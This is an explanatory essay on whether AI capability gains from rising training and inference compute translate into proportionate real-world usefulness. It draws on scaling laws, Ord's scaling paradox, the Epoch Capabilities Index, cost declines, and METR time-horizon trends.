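# Do capability gains from compute translate into proportionate real-world usefulness?

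## What it means for usefulness to keep pace with compute

Large AI models improve partly because their developers use more computing power, or compute, to build and run them. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold altogether. It is much less clear how fast these models' practical value has grown.

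The philosopher Toby Ord set out a pessimistic reading in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and each was visibly better. But Ord observes that in almost any other activity, a 70-fold increase in resources ought to bring a visible improvement, and a method that keeps needing such increases would seem to scale badly.

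Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, starts from nearly the same premise but draws the opposite conclusion. In the February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, he writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that view, each further step in intelligence takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. But Altman argues that the social and economic value of those steps rises so steeply that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

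The two more or less agree about how compute affects a model. They disagree about how valuable a better model is, though even there Ord concedes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures do.

### Compute, capability and usefulness

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to build a model. Inference compute is the number of calculations the finished model performs each time it does a task, so the developer's inference costs grow with use. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *More compute, more capability* that extra inference compute can go toward one long attempt, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or several separate attempts, of which one may succeed. Inference compute is usually measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word.

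Developers also find better training methods and better data, which let them reach the same level of ability with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. Researchers multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get effective compute. For example, a training run with five times the calculations and methods three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute. The efficiency gain is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that range means effective compute grows by a factor of between 10 and 250 a year, and any estimate of what a unit of effective compute yields is just as uncertain.

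Ord argues that such gains only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor, without changing the shape of the curve. That may be too strong. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design grew from about 6 times to 26 times as training compute rose thirtyfold. A method whose advantage grows with compute makes the curve steeper. But the experiments were very small by today's standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

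Capability means what a model can do under test conditions. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Usefulness means the value people get in practice, such as time saved, work accepted, money earned or research advanced. The two can differ widely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of the bar exam in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers, but the exam emphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are good at, over the practical skills lawyers need, which are much harder to test at a computer. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how useful a model would be in legal practice.

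Usefulness has no single natural unit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) prefers revenue because it is the hardest measure to game, but acknowledges that price and value can differ. For instance, competition from freely available models can hold prices well below what the product is worth to its users.

### Three relationships

Let C be compute, U be usefulness, and a and b be constants that vary by case. Much of the argument about returns to compute is over which of three formulas fits.

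- **Proportionate:** U = aC. Ten times the compute gives ten times the usefulness.
- **Power-law:** U = aC^b. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies usefulness by the same factor, 10^b.
- **Logarithmic:** U = a + b log C, with the logarithm in base 10. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount, b.

The table starts every case at a usefulness of 1.

| Relationship | At the start | 10× compute | 100× compute | 1,000× compute |
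|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, U = C | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power-law, U = C^0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Power-law, U = C^0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Logarithmic, U = 1 + log C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For forecasting, the size of a curve's constants matters more than whether the curve is a power law or a logarithm. A power law always overtakes a logarithm eventually, but this can take a very large increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.1, the power law in the table stays below the logarithmic curve until compute has grown about fifty billionfold.

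Economists compare such relationships by their elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Proportionate returns have an elasticity of one. The elasticity of a power law is its exponent, b, at every scale. The elasticity of a logarithmic relationship is b/(2.3U), so it shrinks as usefulness, U, grows. In the table it falls from 0.43 at the start to 0.11 after a thousandfold increase in compute.

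Measured elasticities vary widely with the output being measured. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with professionals who used AI models of different sizes, links a tenfold increase in training compute to a 6.3% cut in the time a task takes, which is an elasticity of about 0.03 for work done per hour. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute lets the same person do about a fifth more work per hour. AISI measured the length of cybersecurity tasks an AI agent can finish, defining length as the time a skilled human would need. When it raised the best models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Sevenfold longer tasks for twentyfold more compute is an elasticity of about 0.65. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the first concerns training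 compute and the second inference compute, but quoting only one could make returns to compute look either very low or fairly high.

The choice of unit can change which formula fits. In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly logarithmically with the token budget, while the length of task within reach multiplied. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains how both can be true of the same models. On the software tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, every additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved goes with about one doubling of the task length a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a human, so a linear rise in scores corresponds to an exponential rise in hours. Lewis concludes that neither scale measures capability itself. Running speed has a true zero and can meaningfully be doubled, but a footballer who runs twice as fast is not twice as good at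 football.

Percentage changes are not meaningful on some scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, has an arbitrary zero. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale. A 10% increase in ECI therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does the elasticity of ECI with respect to compute.

### Why logarithmic returns are not a plateau

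It is tempting to hear "logarithmic" as "about to stop". Whether progress stops depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose compute multiplies by a factor g every year. Its logarithm then rises by the same amount, log g, every year, and a logarithmic output rises by b log g. Plotted against time, that is a straight line. Fivefold annual growth adds 0.7b a year for as long as it lasts. (Under a power law the same growth in compute would make usefulness itself grow exponentially, by about 120% a year with an exponent of 0.5 and 17% a year with an exponent of 0.1.)

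Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out. Training compute grew exponentially over the same period. Not all 14 points can be credited to training compute, since methods also improved and models used more inference compute. The corresponding rate for models without this kind of reasoning is only 6 points a year.

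Logarithmic returns do mean that each additional gain of b in output takes ten times the compute of the one before. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, explains that the energy a training run consumes equals its compute divided by the efficiency of the hardware and software, so developers can sustain steady gains only if efficiency keeps doubling or their budgets keep growing. If neither happened, and a developer ran the same machines year after year, total compute would grow by equal amounts instead of equal multiples. Going from one year's worth of compute to two would add 0.3b to the output, but going from ten years' worth to eleven would add only 0.04b, which would resemble a plateau.

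Most of the growth in compute currently comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, while the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold. Together, these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but budgets cannot keep expanding forever. If developers froze spending on each training run and chips kept improving at the same rate, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, and an output that rises with the logarithm of compute would grow at about a quarter of its present speed. Better algorithms would add to that growth.

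### The links from compute to value

Several steps separate a training run from anything a customer would pay for. More compute raises test scores, and models with higher scores tend to finish longer tasks. If the results are good enough to accept, people may work faster or hand over whole pieces of work. Companies may then earn more, and the economy or scientific research may speed up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress the later steps, in which companies must turn models into products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws may have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

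The strength of such a chain is the product of the elasticities along it, as Cunningham and colleagues show for the feedback loops inside AI research. AISI's figure of 0.65 for the link from inference compute to task length is therefore compatible with value growing either more slowly or faster than compute, depending on the link from task length to value. If a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, that second elasticity is one and the whole chain stays at 0.65, so value grows more slowly than compute. Ben West, a participant in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), calls this the naive reading, since it amounts to paying the AI a constant hourly wage, and finds it implausible. If doubling the length of a task instead quadruples its value, the second elasticity is two and the chain comes to 1.3, so value grows faster than compute. If companies are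 slow to reorganise and the second elasticity is only 0.2, the chain comes to 0.13.

Altman's position can be written in the same way. Let a test score S follow S = a + b log C, and let every extra point of S multiply value by 10^m. Value is then proportional to C^(bm), a power law with elasticity bm. Value keeps pace with compute exactly when bm equals one, meaning that a tenfold increase in compute raises intelligence enough to increase value tenfold. Altman calls the growth of value with intelligence "super-exponential", which would eventually push the elasticity above one, but *Three Observations* offers no measurement of that growth.

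Some links may be steep, because a small gain can matter a great deal if it carries a model across a threshold. Lewis suggests that an autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, and that nearly all of its value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises a similar possibility for inference: a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that no number of $100 queries could. But links can also flatten. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires, and progress in narrow capabilities need not carry over to broad ones. Elasticities can also change over time, as one input after another runs short.

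One could compare growth in compute directly with growth in revenue. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) does this for OpenAI, whose finances Friar runs. From 2023 to 2025, the company's compute grew 9.5-fold and its annualised revenue about tenfold, which would imply an elasticity of almost exactly one. In the discussion thread, Ord accepts the numbers but disputes that interpretation. Revenue depends on competition, the supply of new customers and how useful extra intelligence is to each of them, so Ord argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these factors produced an exponent of one and kept it there while the methods of scaling changed. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue largely determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Friar believes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and money faster. They could both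 be right, because a shortage of compute can limit sales in a year of strong demand even if a tenfold increase in compute would not increase sales tenfold.

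## How test scores rise with compute

Researchers have measured how models' test performance changes with compute better than they have measured any later link between compute and value. Their oldest test is the task language models are trained on, predicting the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 400 has a loss of about 6, and one that gives it 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.

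### Scaling laws for prediction loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained many models of different sizes. They found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law with a very small exponent:

L ∝ C^−0.05

Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only 11%, and the 70-fold increase from one GPT generation to the next cuts it by 19%. Kaplan's team found similar laws for the amount of training text and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. By the exponents in Ord's essay for Forethought, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much text or about 8,000 times as many parameters.

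Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Lu gives the formula in its standard form:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training takes roughly C = 6ND calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best split, the formula reduces to L = E + K·C^−κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting the split lowered the loss without extra compute.

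The term E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every word of a text. More compute can reduce only the loss above E. Lu illustrates the law with κ = 0.063, which means that halving this excess loss takes about 60,000 times more compute.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord argues that people have misread these results as good news. Charts of scaling laws usually have logarithmic scales on both axes, and the plotting software stretches the line from one corner to the other, so any power law looks like a steady decline. On Kaplan's chart for compute, the vertical axis covers only about a factor of three, while the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude. Ord calculates that if accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it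 needs grow as a power of its size, but those powers are rarely higher than 3.

A chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 looks even worse. It plots the model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, once against training compute and once against inference compute, which lets the model think for longer. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line in both plots, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Ord notes that linear gains from exponentially growing resources are typical of brute force, where a program tries every possible solution in turn.

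Ord argues that the scaling laws impressed researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before them, and the possible rewards included replacing more than half of all human labour. Ord also allows that financial returns might grow faster than costs. If they do, each company has reason to invest as much as it can, which would explain why a few very large developers dominate the industry.

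Ord makes a strong case that performance is insensitive to compute on the measures researchers usually plot, and that a smooth line on such a chart is no evidence that progress takes little compute. The comparison with intractable problems is less convincing. Computer scientists measure resources against the size of a problem, such as the number of cities on a delivery route, and doubling the number of cities doubles the size of the problem. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model to be twice as good at predicting text. Ord also observes that the curve in Hoffmann's paper bends away from a straight line, and interprets this as even worse scaling than a power law. But a floor on the loss would produce such a bend by itself. If some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, a model can get close to the best possible predictions while its total loss hardly changes.

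### The missing unit

Whether returns to compute look poor often depends on the unit of measurement. When a millionfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3, the probability that a model gives to the right token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. The loss halves while the probability rises twentyfold, so the elasticity is 0.05 by the first measure and 0.22 by the second. Neither measure is the correct one, and neither shows how much the better model is worth to a customer.

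Percentage scores have the same problem. The table converts four scores into other units, including odds, which are the number of right answers for every wrong one.

| Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 questions | Odds of a right answer | Elo points above an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 250 | 3 | 191 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 382 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 798 |

The step from 50% to 75% is the largest in percentage points, but the step from 90% to 99% is the largest in odds. This matters for a chart like o1's. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, taking a model from 20% to 40%, 60% and then 80%. In accuracy, the returns are logarithmic. The odds, however, go from 0.25 to 0.67, 1.5 and 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies them by somewhere between 2.3 and 2.7. Measured in odds, the same results are close to a power law with an exponent of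 0.4. (The straight line in accuracy cannot continue for long in any case, since no model can score above 100%.)

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, come closer to having a real unit. Anywhere on the scale, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player's odds of winning are ten to one, and every extra 120 points doubles those odds. Evaluators can rate language models in the same way by asking people to choose between two answers. The odds of winning are roughly what players in a contest care about, but most work is not a contest. If two translations are identical except for one misplaced comma, careful readers will pick the clean one nearly every time. The Elo gap will be very large, even though the comma may barely affect how useful the translation is.

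This reply weakens Ord's case without supporting the opposite one. If it is right, the slope of a line on a test does not show whether scaling is a good or a poor investment. Researchers often choose the measurement scale for convenience. Epoch AI, for example, takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, because that puts progress on a roughly straight line.

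One part of Ord's argument doesn't require a unit of capability. It compares how much compute or money it takes to reach one score with how much it takes to reach a higher one. Compute and dollars have natural units, so "the next ten points on this test took ten times the compute" is meaningful, whatever those ten points are worth.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put many benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve. Scores are near zero when capability is far below difficulty, near 100% when it is far above, and change most in between. Epoch AI then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the published scores. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same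 benchmark. It also avoids the ceiling at 100%, because harder benchmarks can still distinguish models that score near 100% on easier ones.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so only the distance between two models is meaningful, and even that depends on the shape of the assumed curve. A different curve could fit the data about as well but widen or narrow the gap between two strong models relative to the gap between two weak ones.

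Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In Epoch AI's data on the 13 reasoning models that held the top score when they came out, scores rose from 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026. Extending that trend of 14 points a year to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the prediction interval.

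Differences of a few points deserve some caution because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Lee reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 169 in the October standings in *The Epoch Brief*. Three points are more than two months of progress at the current pace. Epoch AI fitted the trend line to data from 1 September, so part of Fable 5.2's lead over the line may come from such a recalculation.

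The mix of tests also affects the results. Lee calculated separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Including more mathematics in the index would have widened Astra's overall lead, while including more programming could have reversed it. The mix can also distort the trend over time. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics and code, so if benchmarks have also shifted toward those subjects, some of the acceleration comes from the change in tests rather than from better models.

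Scores have risen by 14 points a year while training compute has grown fivefold a year, which works out to 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But that figure includes gains from everything else that improved. Comparing models within a family better isolates the effect of compute, because the developer trains several sizes by much the same method. Meta trained each size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the version with 70 billion parameters took about ten times the compute of the version with 7 billion. Epoch AI scores the larger model at 114 and the smaller at 98, a difference of 15 points before rounding. Llama 3.1 came in sizes from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and its scores run from 115 to 129, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Most of that gain came between the small and middle sizes, and the sixfold increase in compute from the middle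 size to the largest added less than 4 points.

If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 to 15 points, a year's growth in compute would account for 6 to 11 of the 14 points, with the rest coming from better methods and longer reasoning. This is a rough estimate from older and smaller models whose scores have wide error ranges, but it suggests that each tenfold increase has added a fairly steady number of points, so each further gain of the same size has required much more compute than the last.

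Those points do not directly measure how well a model does practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### The falling price of a given score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has dropped by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this decline at four times the pace for DNA sequencing and 18 times the pace for lithium batteries.

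Individual cases vary widely around that average. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, at a cost of about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates this as a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, whereas the average rate would have produced about a 40-fold fall. An earlier study by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. That study compared prices per token, but Roodman's cost per question is the better guide for reasoning models, which can use many tokens on a single question.

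Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose 37-fold over most of a decade, from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, which accounts for about a sixth of the 13-fold annual fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. The true share may be larger, because raw speed understates how much new chips help with running trained models. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The rest of the fall comes from smaller models that match older large ones, better software for running them, and perhaps companies accepting lower profit margins.

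How much work a unit of compute can do depends heavily on how good the output has to be. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or almost 2 billion using cheaper ones.

The price decline partly answers Ord, who has argued in later work that inference costs will slow AI progress. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Ord argues that this training lets models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Harder tasks often need more steps, so customers pay for more tokens every time, whereas developers pay for training only once. Epoch AI accepts much of this argument but replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. If the 13-fold annual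 decline applied to long tasks too, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

It is uncertain whether the decline applies to long tasks, since Roodman's benchmarks consist of exam questions and games. The decline also starts only after some model has reached a given score. A company that needs the best performance available still pays the current price, and developers who want a higher score than anyone has reached face the steep part of the curve.

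### How efficiency enters the scaling law

Better algorithms also lower the cost of training. Estimates of how fast have risen over the years, though the tasks they cover are not really comparable. Lu cites research by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. In January 2025 Ord used a figure of about threefold a year for language models. Epoch AI's current best guess is the tenfold a year mentioned earlier. At that rate, algorithms would supply about 59% of the annual growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Across its full range of estimates, their share runs from 30% to 71%.

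A tenfold efficiency gain every year contributes as much to annual progress as a tenfold annual increase in compute would, without the extra spending on chips. This holds even if each gain changes only a constant, as Ord argues.

Lu argues that the C in the scaling law should stand for "logical compute", the work that a standard version of the model would require, however the developer carries it out. The energy needed to deliver that work depends on efficiency, which Lu splits into four factors: the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the design of the model and the software that coordinates the machines. For instance, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token can deliver the same logical compute with less energy. Greater efficiency doesn't change the law's exponent, but it reduces the energy needed to reach a given point on the curve.

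Suppose that a developer's annual energy budget stays fixed and that efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, total logical compute has grown from its starting level by a factor of

1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)

and the excess loss has fallen to that factor raised to the power −κ. The table applies Lu's formula over ten years, with κ = 0.063.

| Growth in efficiency | Growth in total compute | Fall in excess loss |
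|---|---|---|
| None | 11-fold | 14% |
| Doubles every two years | 90-fold | 25% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 350-fold | 31% |
| Tenfold every year | 4 billion-fold | 75% |

The second row is close to Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. At that pace, three quarters of the excess loss would still remain after ten years. Lu and Ord both accept that the underlying curve is shallow, but Lu calls for repeated gains in efficiency, while Ord sees the shallowness as a sign that much better methods may exist. Ord points out that people reach general intelligence without reading an entire internet of text. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently, they could run it at once on the data centres built for today's models, and capabilities might jump.

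Lu's formula cannot predict how fast efficiency will improve. Lu acknowledges that AI has no shared timetable like the one the semiconductor industry organised around. The formula also has the strongest support for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent law for reinforcement learning or inference, which have contributed more of the recent progress.

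## How small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks AI can finish

Scaling laws describe prediction loss, which is measured on individual tokens, and most benchmarks score individual answers. Paid work usually takes many steps, and an early mistake can ruin all the later ones. Some researchers therefore argue that small gains in accuracy on a single step produce large gains on long tasks. If so, usefulness could grow quickly even though loss falls slowly as compute increases.

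### The compounding argument

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. If errors at different steps are independent, the model finishes the task with probability p^k. The length it finishes half the time, H, is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p, is small, H is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the task length H.

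| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a one-step test, but on a long task it lets the model complete about ten times as many steps, on average, before making an error.

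An early forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, used this reasoning to defend heavy spending on compute. The post originally called the improvement exponential, but a commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that p^k is only a polynomial in p. The feasible length, H, does grow faster than linearly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call the growth hyperbolic, because H rises without limit as p approaches 100%.

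That sounds explosive, but p may approach 100% very slowly as compute grows. Suppose the error per step follows a power law, ε = cC^−a, where c is a constant. Then

H ≈ (0.69/c) · C^a

Task length therefore grows as a power law in compute, not logarithmically. Its elasticity is a, the same exponent at which the error rate falls, so compounding turns fewer errors into longer tasks without making the relationship steeper.

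With a = 0.05, the exponent Kaplan's team found for prediction loss, ten times the compute lengthens the tasks AI can finish by only 12%, and a thousand times the compute by 41%. With a = 0.3, ten times the compute doubles their length. Task length grows in proportion to compute only if a = 1, so that ten times the compute cuts errors tenfold. The compounding argument therefore can't justify the cost of scaling unless errors on the steps of a task fall much faster than prediction loss.

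The error rate per step might fall faster than prediction loss, because loss averages over every token, including many whose exact wording is unimportant, whereas a step in a task usually has a definite right answer. But the error rate could also have a floor. If one step in a thousand goes wrong however good the model is, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, then H, the number of steps at which the model has a 50% chance of finishing the task, can never exceed 693.

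### An experiment with countable steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep following a plan when it needs no knowledge or planning of its own. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total.

In the first experiment, models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99%, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha's team chose not to fit a scaling law because they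 had at most four sizes in each family, so the experiment gives no value for a.

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long records better, but earlier errors affected them no less. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

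Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed at even four steps when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote helped only a little. The table gives the longest single-turn tasks that leading models of 2025 completed at least 80% of the time, with the accuracy per step that the compounding formula would require.

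| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

A one-step test could hardly distinguish these models, yet GPT-5 could finish tasks 18 times as long as Gemini could. This is good evidence for the compounding argument in a setting built to suit it, but weaker evidence about real-world work. A short computer program could add the numbers perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

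### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes people, not by the number of steps. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

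In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By January 2026 the record was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, judged the forecast much too conservative.

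The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which reports new evaluations of public models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

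A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. The compounding formula implies that a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the one at 50%.

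The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR's more skilled professionals attempted the harder tasks. Their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time too.

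Long tasks have been especially scarce. According to *How to game the METR plot*, frontier progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The November update added much longer tasks, which should improve estimates at the top of the range.

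Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they are. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. The tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive, since it has been on the longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster.

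### What the trend implies for returns to compute

The elasticity is roughly the logarithmic growth of time horizons divided by the logarithmic growth of compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and effective compute about fiftyfold (range 10-fold to 250-fold).

| Doubling time | Growth in task length a year | Elasticity, training compute | Elasticity, effective compute |
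|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 0.74 | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.52) |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.44 | 0.59 (0.42 to 1.0) |

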